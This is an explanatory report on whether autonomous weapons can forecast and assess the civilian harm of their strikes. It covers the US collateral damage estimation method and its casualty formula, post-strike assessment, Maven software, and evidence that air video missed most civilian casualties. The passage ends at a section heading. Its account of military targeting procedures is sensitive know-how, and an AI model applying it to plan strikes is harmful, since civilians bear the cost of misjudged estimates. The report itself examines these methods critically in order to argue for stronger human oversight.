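# Whether Autonomous Weapons Can Assess Their Own Collateral Damage, and What Human Oversight Requires

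## How a strike's civilian harm is forecast, observed and fed back

Collateral damage is the unintended death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian property, from an attack on a military target. Armed forces usually make a collateral damage estimate before attacking a target near civilians, to forecast this harm, and a battle damage assessment afterwards, to judge what the strike destroyed and whom it hurt. People have done both jobs for decades, with growing help from software. In principle, a weapon could do both itself and use the results to decide how to strike next.

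Suppose an air force wants to destroy a weapons workshop in a single-storey building, and a family lives in the house across the alley. In an American-style operation, an analyst enters the bomb, the aim point and the neighbouring buildings into estimation software. The analyst picks a delayed fuse so that the workshop's walls contain much of the blast, and the estimate for the family is zero. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that the estimation method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that its software needs direct input from trained analysts. The estimate also affects who may approve the strike. In an example that former military practitioners give in Just Security, a law and policy journal, a strike forecast to kill two civilians may need approval from a one-star commander, while the lower-ranking targeting team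 can approve one forecast to kill none.

The team approves, and a drone crew releases the bomb. The drone stays overhead for twenty minutes. An analyst compares its video with pictures from the day before and records the workshop as destroyed. The house across the alley is still standing, and nobody is lying in the street. That evening a hospital admits a girl from the house with blast injuries, and she dies two days later. The air force counts her death only if somebody reports it and an officer reviews the report and judges it credible. The staff can then, for example, raise the estimate for houses with that kind of wall or forbid strikes in the street while families are at home.

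An assessment loop consists of estimating the civilian harm, striking, observing the result, counting the harm, and revising the next estimate or the permission to fire. In this example, a person does or approves each step. If the hospital's news of casualties never arrives, the next house of the same kind will again get an estimate of zero civilian harm.

Software can enter the loop as an autonomous weapon system or a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, estimates or assessments to the people who decide. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) locates both in a targeting cycle of four phases: setting goals, developing targets and choosing the means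 of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing its effect. It places autonomous weapons only in the third phase and decision-support systems in several. A weapon that assessed its own collateral damage would therefore also do work from the phases before and after the attack. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon requires much less than this, and some classifications even include landmines.

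Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the separation between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice". Her argument, in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer under time pressure who approves whatever the software proposes adds nothing to the decision. She is probably right about the outcome of any one strike. The distinction still matters for evaluating the feedback loop, because a person using a decision-support system makes a check that others can time, test and improve, and nobody makes that check at the moment of attack when a weapon acts alone.

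### Target damage and civilian harm

Military software for assessing strikes mostly checks whether the target was destroyed, which is a different task from checking whether civilians were hurt. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes the combat assessment function of one widely used targeting program as "evaluating mission effectiveness and refining restrike strategies". For the workshop, that means checking whether it collapsed and whether it needs another bomb. The program also has a tool for estimating collateral damage before a strike, but the description of the assessment afterwards does not mention civilians.

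A weapon could be quite good at judging damage to its target. If the target is a workshop, for example, the attacker knows where it is, has earlier pictures of it and knows roughly what a destroyed workshop looks like, so software can compare images of the same few metres of ground from before and after the strike. Mistakes also tend to be discovered, because a surviving radar will transmit again and a surviving workshop will take deliveries.

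Harm to the family is much harder to assess. Nobody had a list of who was in the house, so there is no baseline for comparison. Roofs hide people, the injured may die days later in another district, and a body seen from above rarely shows whether the dead person was a civilian. If the weapon is a one-way attack drone, its camera is destroyed in the strike. A death that the assessment misses is recorded the same way as no death, and no later signal reveals the mistake, as it would if a radar started up again. People also miss deaths. *Mistakes in War* (2024), which examines errors in US counterterrorism strikes, includes over-reliance on inadequate video footage among the faults of casualty investigations. It also lists targeting errors, including failures to detect civilians, misidentified targets, and cases in which a civilian entered the target area after the weapon's release.

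In a 2019 strike in Barisha, Syria, software supporting a human decision detected a vehicle but did not establish who was inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, image-recognition software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, this was a mistaken attack on civilians, which counts as civilian harm but not as collateral damage in the narrow sense. Civilian harm also includes later effects such as lost water or medical care.

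### The legal rules in outline

Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern the workshop strike. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must aim each attack at a specific military target. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. Feasibility depends on the situation. The practitioners in Just Security point out that sending a second drone to verify a target may not be feasible if another operation needs it more.

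Precautions continue after a strike is approved. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the *Just Security* article regards its main targeting rules as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. If the family's relatives arrive for a wedding ten minutes before the bomb falls, somebody has to notice and be able to call the attack off. Software could help them notice. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the American research organisation CNA, proposes automatic alerts when more people appear near a target or when the scene no longer matches the collateral damage estimate. An autonomous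 weapon must either stop itself or leave a supervisor a way to stop it.

Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, so the girl's death does not by itself make the workshop strike unlawful. An attacker who expected to kill twenty civilians for a trivial gain broke the law even if the building turned out to be empty. An assessment made afterwards still has some legal weight, because the test covers what the attacker knew or should have known, and outcomes can bear on whether the forecast was reasonable. Suppose the air force has bombed thirty such workshops, each time with an estimate of zero, and later found dead or injured civilians next door in six cases. An officer who estimates zero for the thirty-first is ignoring the fact that one in five of the earlier strikes harmed civilians.

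Under that reasoning, a force that never looks next door never collects the six cases, so its estimates of zero go on appearing reasonable. The words "should have known" offer some protection, but an outsider has trouble proving what a proper search would have found. The US does update its estimation method with lessons from earlier operations, but it is less clear how thorough these updates are. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a Joint Staff study in 2010 and a follow-on study in 2018 both called for checking the estimates against real-world data.

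### What software does in 2026

The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, is the best-documented software used both before and after a strike. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces and which began by analyzing drone video. Palantir is the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map-based screen that drew on 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the map. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, order the strike and then watch its effects through surveillance feeds. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands use the system, and Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps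 opened it to all its commands in October 2026.

Several accounts credit Maven with assessment tasks, though none in much detail. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments among its tools, many of them AI-enabled, with the degree of automation varying by task. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists strike damage assessment as one of Maven's three core functions and notes that this part of the system predates large language models, the technology behind chatbots. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* had earlier described a more modest role, in which Maven could store battle damage assessments. By May 2026 the system could review damage reports after an attack and automatically produce new target lists within minutes, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Damage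 reports can therefore feed quickly into target selection, but these accounts do not establish that the post-strike tools look for injured civilians, or that casualties found after one strike change Maven's collateral damage estimate for the next.

More is publicly known about tools that look for civilians before a strike. One Palantir product searches user-selected lists for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites within a chosen distance of a proposed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that the lists always include the global no-strike list, which can be out of date. Outdated records of this general kind appear to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A second Palantir tool scans video, reports and social media for signs of civilians, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding.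 The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has also built on Maven to give commands more information about the civilians around them. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that a separate AI assistant developed by the center cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That figure does not measure whether the assessments were accurate.

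The Pentagon's means of tracking civilian harm after strikes have shrunk. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, a central platform for data on civilian harm was on track for first use on 1 October 2025 when Pentagon components ended its funding. In May 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. The Intercept also reports that the monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there. Incidents and investigations are not directly comparable, and not all of Airwars' entries are settled cases. Even so, a count based on a single investigation could do very little to improve an estimation tool.

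No military has publicly described a fielded weapon that counts the civilians it has hurt and resets its own limits accordingly. Pentagon policy still has humans select every target, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper's assurance that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). But even when an officer approves every target without checking, the software does not change the limits on civilian harm that commanders set. Some weapons do have more autonomy. Ukrainian firms fit drones with small AI models that they can quickly retrain as battlefield conditions change, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and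 Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This retraining is meant to make the models perform better, not to let a drone decide after a strike how much risk to civilians it may accept on the next one. Developers can build autonomous weapons that try to avoid civilians, ABC17 News reported in 2026, but the technology is not ready to weigh how much civilian harm is acceptable.

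### Detecting harm, learning from it and checking both

Whether anyone could trust such a weapon depends on three separate matters, and success in one does not ensure success in the others. The first is whether its sensors, or the reports it receives, would register the girl across the alley. If nobody records her death, a better learning method cannot supply the missing evidence.

A weapon that did register her death would still have to generalize correctly from it. It might become more cautious about that kind of wall, that hour of the evening, or only that one street. If it detects harm in open courtyards but misses harm indoors, it could come to rate crowded houses as safer to strike. A person reviewing one strike at a time might never notice this shift.

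People would also have to be able to check both the observation and the change, which requires knowing which system did what. Records are already inadequate for simpler software. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Project Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. When Airwars investigated a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, the US military replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had said were aimed with the help of AI.

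## Before the strike: how the harm estimate is made and what it leaves out

The fullest public account of how an armed force estimates collateral damage is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all American forces. Newer versions exist, including one from July 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that analysts still learn the same five levels of analysis. Schools at NATO and in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands teach from the same material, so any fault in the method can spread beyond the United States. The evidence on how well the method works comes from strikes that people planned.

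### Five levels of analysis

Before a strike, someone has to answer five questions. Have we positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon? Could we spare them and still achieve the objective by using a different weapon or using this one differently? If not, how many civilian casualties will the strike cause? Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide? Most of the work goes into avoiding harm to civilians, and the analyst estimates casualties only when that harm can't be avoided.

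The analyst draws a danger area around the target or aim point, using distances from tables of weapon effects, and looks for anything civilian inside it. The distance depends on the level.

| Level | What the analyst checks | What a low result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anything civilian lies within reach of almost any conventional US weapon | Almost any of those weapons |
| 2 | The same, for guided weapons only | Guided weapons |
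| 3 | The same, for one particular warhead and fuse | That warhead and fuse, or a warhead with a shorter reach |
| 4 | Blast damage to nearby buildings, usually with the bomb exploding underground or inside the target | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuse |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties the strike would cause | A strike within the casualty limit, sometimes only by day or only by night |

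A low result ends the analysis, and a high one normally sends the analyst to the next level. The danger area shrinks from level to level because the analyst accepts more restrictions on the weapon. These restrictions have drawbacks. For example, a bomb that buries itself before exploding throws fewer fragments into the surrounding area, but it may also do less damage to the target.

Level 1 is the most complex. The analyst confirms that somebody has identified the target and that the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may attack, allow the strike. The analyst then searches the danger area for places such as homes, hospitals, tents and chemical plants. If civilians also use the target itself, the strike needs a Level 5 analysis regardless of the distances involved. Old images are a weak point, since even a month-old one could be badly wrong in a city that people are fleeing. In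 the 2009 version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing seemed to have changed. Under the 2015 version, an analyst without images from the last 90 days must warn the commander of the added risk.

At Levels 1 to 3, a "low" estimate means that a person standing in the open just outside the danger area has a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and instead applies a 1 percent limit on structural damage from blast. If thirty strikes each had one person standing at the edge of the danger area, at a true risk just under 10 percent, about three of them would be seriously wounded, although every estimate was low. The real risk is probably smaller in most cases, because the tables round distances up and assume the least accurate guidance system. But an air force that records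 "zero" for a family across the alley from a workshop may have only a low result, perhaps without any analyst having calculated a casualty figure for them.

An analyst calculates that figure only at Level 5. This happens when the earlier levels cannot produce a low result, when people are likely to be outdoors in the danger area, or when the enemy is using civilians as human shields against their will. For each affected building or open space, the formula is:

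Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The number of people comes from a regional table with separate values for day, night and special events, and for homes, schools, shops, religious buildings and other kinds of place. Commands can replace these values with current intelligence. The casualty factor is the share of those people the analyst expects the strike to hurt. It is 1 for people outdoors and for people in buildings touched by the inner half of the danger area, and 0.25 for people in buildings touched only by the outer half. The analyst adds up the results and rounds the total up to a whole number.

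### A worked example

Suppose an air force wants to bomb a command post, and half of a two-storey apartment house lies in the outer part of the danger area. The house measures 50 by 40 feet, so its two floors total 4,000 square feet, and the affected half is 2,000. The regional table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six by night. The commander may approve strikes with up to two expected casualties.

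| Time and occupancy | People in the affected half | Casualty factor | Estimated casualties | Within the limit of two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, regional table | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | Yes |
| Night, regional table | 12 | 0.25 | 3 | No |
| Day, with displaced families | 16 | 0.25 | 4 | No |
| Night, with displaced families | 24 | 0.25 | 6 | No |

Using the regional table, the analyst reports a low estimate with the restriction "day attack only", and the commander can approve the strike. But if displaced families have moved in with their relatives, both the day and night figures are above the limit. Nine people in that half of the house at midday would be enough to put the day figure over, because the analyst rounds 2.25 up to three. Under the 2015 rules, the decision then goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it. The arithmetic is correct in every row,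 so a supervisor who checked only that would find nothing wrong.

The casualty factor can have a similar effect. If the house stood a few feet closer, the inner half of the danger area would touch one corner, which would raise the factor from 0.25 to 1 and the daytime estimate from one casualty to four.

Wrong occupancy figures are a problem in practice. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures, which he is sure were very old. In Mosul in March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers killed more than 100 civilians in the same building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and earlier observation of daily life had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. Defense Daily reports that the planners did not make even an informal estimate, partly for that reason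 and partly because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known how many people were inside.

### Casualty limits and who approves the strike

The limit of two in the example is what the US military called a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which varied between operations. *Guest Post*, law professor Gregory McNeal's summary of his study of American practice, gives two examples. In Iraq around 2005, a planned strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher if planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, one expected casualty was enough to require that approval.

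The Pentagon removed cutoff values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State, recalls that he sometimes phoned General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, and woke him to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. If Gersten remembers correctly, the cutoff did not stop any of those strikes.

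Supporters of cutoff values think the phone call matters. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that without such a limit, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm, though he gave no figures. Garlasco was more sceptical and saw little use in a limit on a number nobody could trust. Both views are reasonable, because a limit can make a senior person review a strike, but only if the estimate is high enough to reach it. In the example above, the wrong occupancy figure kept the estimate below the limit, so no senior person reviewed the strike.

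Casualty estimation has continued since the cutoff values were dropped. The 2026 course still has a three-hour lesson on Level 5, and former practitioners still say that strikes expected to kill more people need approval from higher ranks. Outsiders usually do not know the limits for a current operation, so they cannot check whether the right person approved a strike.

### What the estimate leaves out

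The Joint Chiefs of Staff are fairly open about the gaps. They warn analysts and commanders not to treat the estimate as an exact science or as ground truth, meaning what actually happens at the site. Several kinds of harm are missing from it or poorly covered:

- The estimate does not cover people walking down the street or driving past, unless the military can predict that they will be there.
- It does not cover secondary explosions, for example of ammunition stored at the target, because nobody can predict them consistently. The Pentagon's explanation for the deaths in Mosul was that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State.
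- The analyst assumes that the weapon will work as designed, so malfunctions and unknown delivery errors are not included.
- Debris from buildings hit by blast had proved a significant hazard in real operations, but by 2015 the military had not worked out its effects.
- The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat open ground the dangerous distance can be much larger.
- Tank guns, most aircraft guns and small rockets fired directly at a target do not require an estimate at all.

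The estimate also leaves out most later effects. Specialists can add casualties from toxic clouds and floods, but the worksheet has no line for people who die because a hospital lost power. Under the 2015 rules, a strike that is likely to damage a power line serving civilians is still rated "low" at Level 5 if nothing else civilian is nearby.

For urgent strikes, aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a rougher "field" estimate, usually a spoken one. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode with more opportunity for risk. They also say the method must not limit a commander's right of self-defence. Commanders may therefore have the weakest estimates in the fast-moving situations that autonomous weapons are often meant for.

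The most serious gap is misidentification. The analysis begins after somebody has decided that the target is military, and the analyst only confirms that this decision was made. Suppose the supposed command post is really a bakery with twenty people at work. Because the analyst believes the target is purely military, nobody counts the people inside as civilians. If the bakery stands alone in a field, the strike gets a low result at Level 1, the safest category. A low estimate means only that the weapon is unlikely to hurt people around the target, since the analysis doesn't test whether the target was correctly identified. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

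### How accurate the estimates are

The best-known figures on the method's record are favourable. McNeal used interviews, training materials, official documents and leaks, and found that civilian casualties occurred in fewer than 1 percent of Central Command's pre-planned operations that followed the method. Failure to identify the target caused 70 percent of these cases, and weapon malfunctions caused 22 percent. A commander had knowingly accepted the civilian casualties as proportionate in only 8 percent. At these rates, 10,000 such operations would include fewer than 100 with civilian casualties, and at most about eight in which a commander had accepted them in advance.

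These figures do not show that the estimates were accurate. A force could keep its rate under 1 percent by mostly striking isolated targets, even if its estimates for city streets were poor. The figures also leave out urgent strikes in support of troops, like the one in Mosul. The three causes add up to 100 percent, so there is no obvious category for a strike that hit the right target with a working bomb but killed people the analyst had not expected. Such cases may have been extremely rare, or the military may have missed them or counted them under another cause.

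A proper check would measure calibration, the match between forecast and outcome. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 10 percent of strikes given a 10 percent chance of civilian harm will cause it, and a hundred strikes estimated at one casualty each will cause about a hundred in total. In 2018 Larry Lewis, who had worked on the Joint Staff's 2010 study of civilian casualties, wrote with a co-author in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* that the estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". They allowed that the estimates might be too high in some situations, and that correcting them would then give commanders more freedom to strike.

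The Pentagon's regular updates to the method do not contradict Lewis. The distances in the tables come from weapons tests, combat observations and physical models, so the military has some evidence about how far fragments fly. But it could still be wrong about how many people live in the apartment house, or how often strikes with a low estimate hurt someone. When Defense Daily asked in 2021 how well the estimation software worked, a spokesman said it was "generally not practical" to isolate one tool's effect on civilian casualties, because so many other things affect them. Lewis strongly disagreed and said that differences between predicted and actual harm made such statistics necessary. The spokesman has a point about cause and effect, but a calibration study can compare what analysts predicted with what happened without working out how many lives a tool saved.

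No such study appears to have become public since then. Garlasco said that in more than twenty years of work on the subject he had never seen the Pentagon reconcile predicted casualties with actual ones. He also said that ground investigations, which could supply the actual numbers, had stopped in 2015. Such a study has probably become less likely. The data platform that lost its funding in 2025 would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard format, which is roughly what a calibration study would need. According to the DoD Inspector General, the Army had finished three of the platform's five planned test releases. The Pentagon had also rejected a 2024 recommendation from congressional auditors to set measures for whether its civilian harm plan was having any effect.

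A calibration study would also need accurate casualty counts, because adjusting the estimates to match counts that miss casualties could make the estimates worse. The Just Security article calls this link between low counts and low estimates a vicious cycle.

### The dispute over putting numbers on proportionality

The rule of proportionality sets no numerical threshold for excessive harm, and some lawyers want commanders to have a more structured way to judge it. Wright analyses American practice, argues that states need further methods to clarify such judgements, and proposes a seven-step targeting procedure. If two commanders assess a strike on the same apartment house and one expects one casualty while the other expects ten, a standard method helps them find out why. Investigators can also compare a written estimate with the result, which they can hardly do with a commander's statement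 that the risk was acceptable.

*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, makes the opposing case. It traces the reliance on numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI systems, and argues that relying too much on computed estimates can displace the contextual judgement that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. It also argues that commanders must take all feasible precautions before and while they weigh proportionality. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett similarly complain in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that states accept a certain level of civilian harm rather than take time-consuming precautions first.

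Gersten's history of the cutoff value, in Defense Daily, gives the critics some support. He traces it to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, when a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Central Command then held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. As Gersten tells it, the purpose was largely to let commanders act without lawyers second-guessing them. A commander with a limit of six and an estimate of four could go ahead. Commanders could therefore use a number meant to inform a legal judgement to end the discussion, which is close to what the critics fear.

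The American method does not require anyone to use the number in this way. Its fifth question has two separate parts, whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander must decide, and the cutoff value answers only the second. Four expected deaths may be excessive if the target is a parked truck, even with a limit of 30. A strike above the limit may still be lawful if the target is important enough. The French joint doctrine centre CICDE (2014) similarly presents its estimation method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. Numbers seem worth keeping for forecasting harm and deciding who must approve a strike, as long as nobody treats a figure below the limit as proof that the strike is proportionate. The method has no number for military advantage, so even perfect casualty figures could not settle whether a strike is proportionate.

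### What automation changes

Analysts can do the whole calculation by hand, but they have used software for years. A program called DCiDE helped them produce estimates, and a newer tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, later absorbed it and automated more of the work. Software can measure distances, look up values in tables, multiply, and repeat the calculation whenever something changes. That would be an improvement, because estimates go out of date quickly, and a weapon or its operators could check again in the last minute before release. Lewis and his co-author suggested using machine learning to find the situations in which estimates tend to be wrong. Garlasco was working with a university on using mobile phone data to show when people were present in an area.

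Automating the estimate does not by itself correct its inputs. A person or a system still has to decide whether a shed is habitable, what a wall is made of, whether civilians use the target and how many people are at home. An automated system can hide these guesses behind a precise-looking result. Under the 2015 instruction, the commander must hear about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures used to reduce the harm, and designers would have to build that disclosure into the software. Training offers only modest protection, because the Joint Targeting School course's lesson on automated tools lasts one hour, comes after the exams and is not required for qualification.

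Harm estimates are harder to supervise when targets are generated quickly. Dorsey and Moffett write that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour during the war with Iran. If each target needed an estimate, a hundred analysts would have six minutes for each one. They could probably confirm that the software had drawn the danger area correctly, but they would have little time to find out whether displaced families had moved into an apartment building inside it. If the software used the same wrong occupancy figure for every house in a city, it would skew all of those estimates in the same direction.

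The Joint Chiefs designed the estimate for a commander to use, but an autonomous weapon would have to use it without one. Under the American method, a result above the limit sends the decision to someone more senior. A weapon that has lost contact with its operators cannot do this, so it would have to call off the strike. A result below the limit would be more dangerous, because the weapon would strike without anyone checking that the target was really a command post.

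## After the strike: how much civilian harm sensors can detect

A battle damage assessment starts within minutes of a strike and can continue for weeks. American doctrine divides it into three phases. Suppose the air force has bombed the command post beside the apartment house. In the first phase, an analyst watches the video from the aircraft or the weapon, reads the crew's report and decides whether the bomb hit and what it visibly damaged. In the second, analysts compare images from before and after the strike, add other intelligence such as intercepted radio traffic, and judge whether the command post can still function. In the third, they assess how its loss has affected the enemy's command network as a whole.

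All three phases are about the target. Analysts assess civilian harm in a separate step, the collateral damage assessment, in which they examine damage outside the target's boundary and compare it with the forecast. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022), a RAND study that Congress required, notes that this step was optional for American commanders until 2019. The study also found that after a mission, intelligence staff generally moved on to the next objective unless somebody reported civilian harm.

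The sources of evidence differ in what they can show about civilians, and in how much of the work a machine could do alone:

| Source of evidence | What it can show about civilians | Could a machine do the work alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the strike, within minutes | People hit in the open or in vehicles | Yes, if a camera is still watching |
| Later satellite or drone images, within hours or days | Damage to neighbouring buildings | Mostly, if the images arrive |
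| Intercepts, informants and local reports, within days or weeks | Some deaths indoors, and some names | Partly, since software can sort reports but depends on people to make them |
| A visit to the site, if there is one | Remains, survivors' accounts, who lived there | No |

A drone that survives its own attack could inspect the site itself if it has enough fuel to stay. A one-way munition is destroyed in the attack, so another drone, a satellite or a person has to look. If a second drone arrives three hours later, neighbours may already have carried the injured away, leaving a street that looks the same as one where nobody was hurt.

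No public data show how well a weapon performs any of these jobs after its own strikes. The evidence comes from strikes that people planned and assessed, most of them American air strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

### Missed casualties in 19 of 21 cases

The most direct measurement comes from an unpublished internal study by the US Defense Department. In 90 percent of the cases analysed, initial aerial assessments in Afghanistan missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors*. The article covered *In Search of Answers*, a 2020 report by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute that drew attention to the study.

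McNerney and colleagues report that in Afghanistan in 2010, assessments based on air video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases. These are almost certainly the numbers behind that percentage, and they trace back to Larry Lewis and the Joint Staff's 2010 study. Lewis also co-wrote the RAND report and wrote or co-wrote several of the other studies, so the agreement among these studies is weaker support than it seems. Nobody outside the government appears to have been able to check the 21 cases.

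Twenty-one cases is a small sample. If it had been a random sample of all strikes that harmed civilians, the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent, and even 70 percent would be bad.

The study included only strikes in which investigators on the ground eventually found that civilians had been hurt. Its figure is therefore a detection rate, the share of harmful strikes in which the video assessment noticed the harm. For strikes that troops later investigated, that rate was about 10 percent. This does not mean that nine in ten strikes harmed civilians or that nine in ten assessments were wrong, because the study excluded strikes that hurt nobody, including those the video assessed correctly.

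The selection could skew the result in either direction. Troops may have gone mainly to places where villagers complained after the video had shown nothing, which would make air video look worse in the study than it was in general. But the sample also leaves out deaths that nobody on the ground reported or investigated, and the video probably missed most of those too, which would make it look better than it was. The safest conclusion is that air video alone often missed civilian casualties, even in a war where the United States had many drones and a lot of experience.

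The United States could discover these misses because it had troops nearby. Lewis told PBS NewsHour that the 100,000 soldiers in Afghanistan "were basically sensors" who could go and find out what had happened (*Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*). *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) says that American forces there came to use ground troops for damage assessments when they could, because these assessments were far less likely to miss civilian harm. The coalition mostly lacked that option in Iraq and Syria. Even where troops were present, site inspections were uncommon. The 2020 report reviewed 228 American investigations of alleged civilian casualties from 2002 to 2015 and found that only 16 percent included one.

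### People inside buildings

In 2018 the Joint Staff reviewed 191 incidents in the campaign against Islamic State in which the US military accepted that civilian casualties had probably occurred. McNerney and colleagues report that military sources had helped to identify 168 of them, or 88 percent. This seems at first to contradict the official Afghan figures, but reports from outside the military accounted for 58 percent of the casualties identified between 2015 and 2017.

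The military's sensors were good at detecting a few people hit in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at detecting people hit inside a building, where one bomb can kill dozens. As a result, someone evaluating the military's sources would give them 88 percent by counting incidents but 42 percent by counting casualties. If both figures describe the same incidents, those that only outsiders reported had on average about ten times as many casualties as the others. Both scores are probably too high, because neither includes harm that nobody confirmed.

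A thermal camera doesn't help much when people are buried under a collapsed roof, because rubble also blocks body heat. As Lewis told PBS NewsHour, the attacker doesn't know who is in the building before the strike either, so the forecast and the assessment tend to be wrong about the same houses.

The Mosul strike of March 2017, which planners had not expected to hurt any civilians, shows how much a site visit can add. From the air, the result was a collapsed building where the crew had aimed. An American team inspected the site twice. The Intercept reports that finding the bodies on the lower floors took a site visit, and identifying them took conversations with relatives. Official investigators counted 105 dead civilians, 101 in the building and four next door. The Intercept gives 137 to 140, and the difference roughly matches the 36 other people who were reportedly in the building but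 whom investigators could not account for. Even two inspections by a team with access to witnesses left dozens of people unaccounted for, and overhead sensors could not have determined what happened to them.

The attention Mosul got was exceptional. A strike near Raqqa, Syria, three days later was more typical. American aircraft bombed a former school that the military believed about 30 Islamic State fighters were using. When reports of civilian deaths soon followed, officials reviewed the surveillance images, saw no clear sign of civilians in the rubble and rejected the reports as not credible. Investigators from Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed survivors and relatives on the ground, and learned that displaced families had been living in the school. Human Rights Watch named 40 people killed in the strike, according to RAND's Doug Irving. The military announced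 in June 2018, fifteen months after the strike, that it had reversed its finding.

The images of the school were probably accurate, but they showed a wrecked building, and it was a mistake to expect them to show anything else. Irving writes that the RAND researchers saw the same pattern dozens of times in the battle for Raqqa. No amount of care by the reviewer would have removed the camera's limit. What officials should conclude when they see no harm is a separate problem that comes after it.

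Airwars (2018) found the same bias when it compared official and local accounts of the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. The coalition's admissions of civilian harm were clearly skewed towards events visible from the air. Airwars used this finding to challenge the British government, whose assessment at the time was that its strikes in the two cities had harmed no civilians. A count of zero from a force that relies on air surveillance is weak evidence of what happened in a dense city, whatever the truth about any particular British strike.

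### Bodies recorded as combatants

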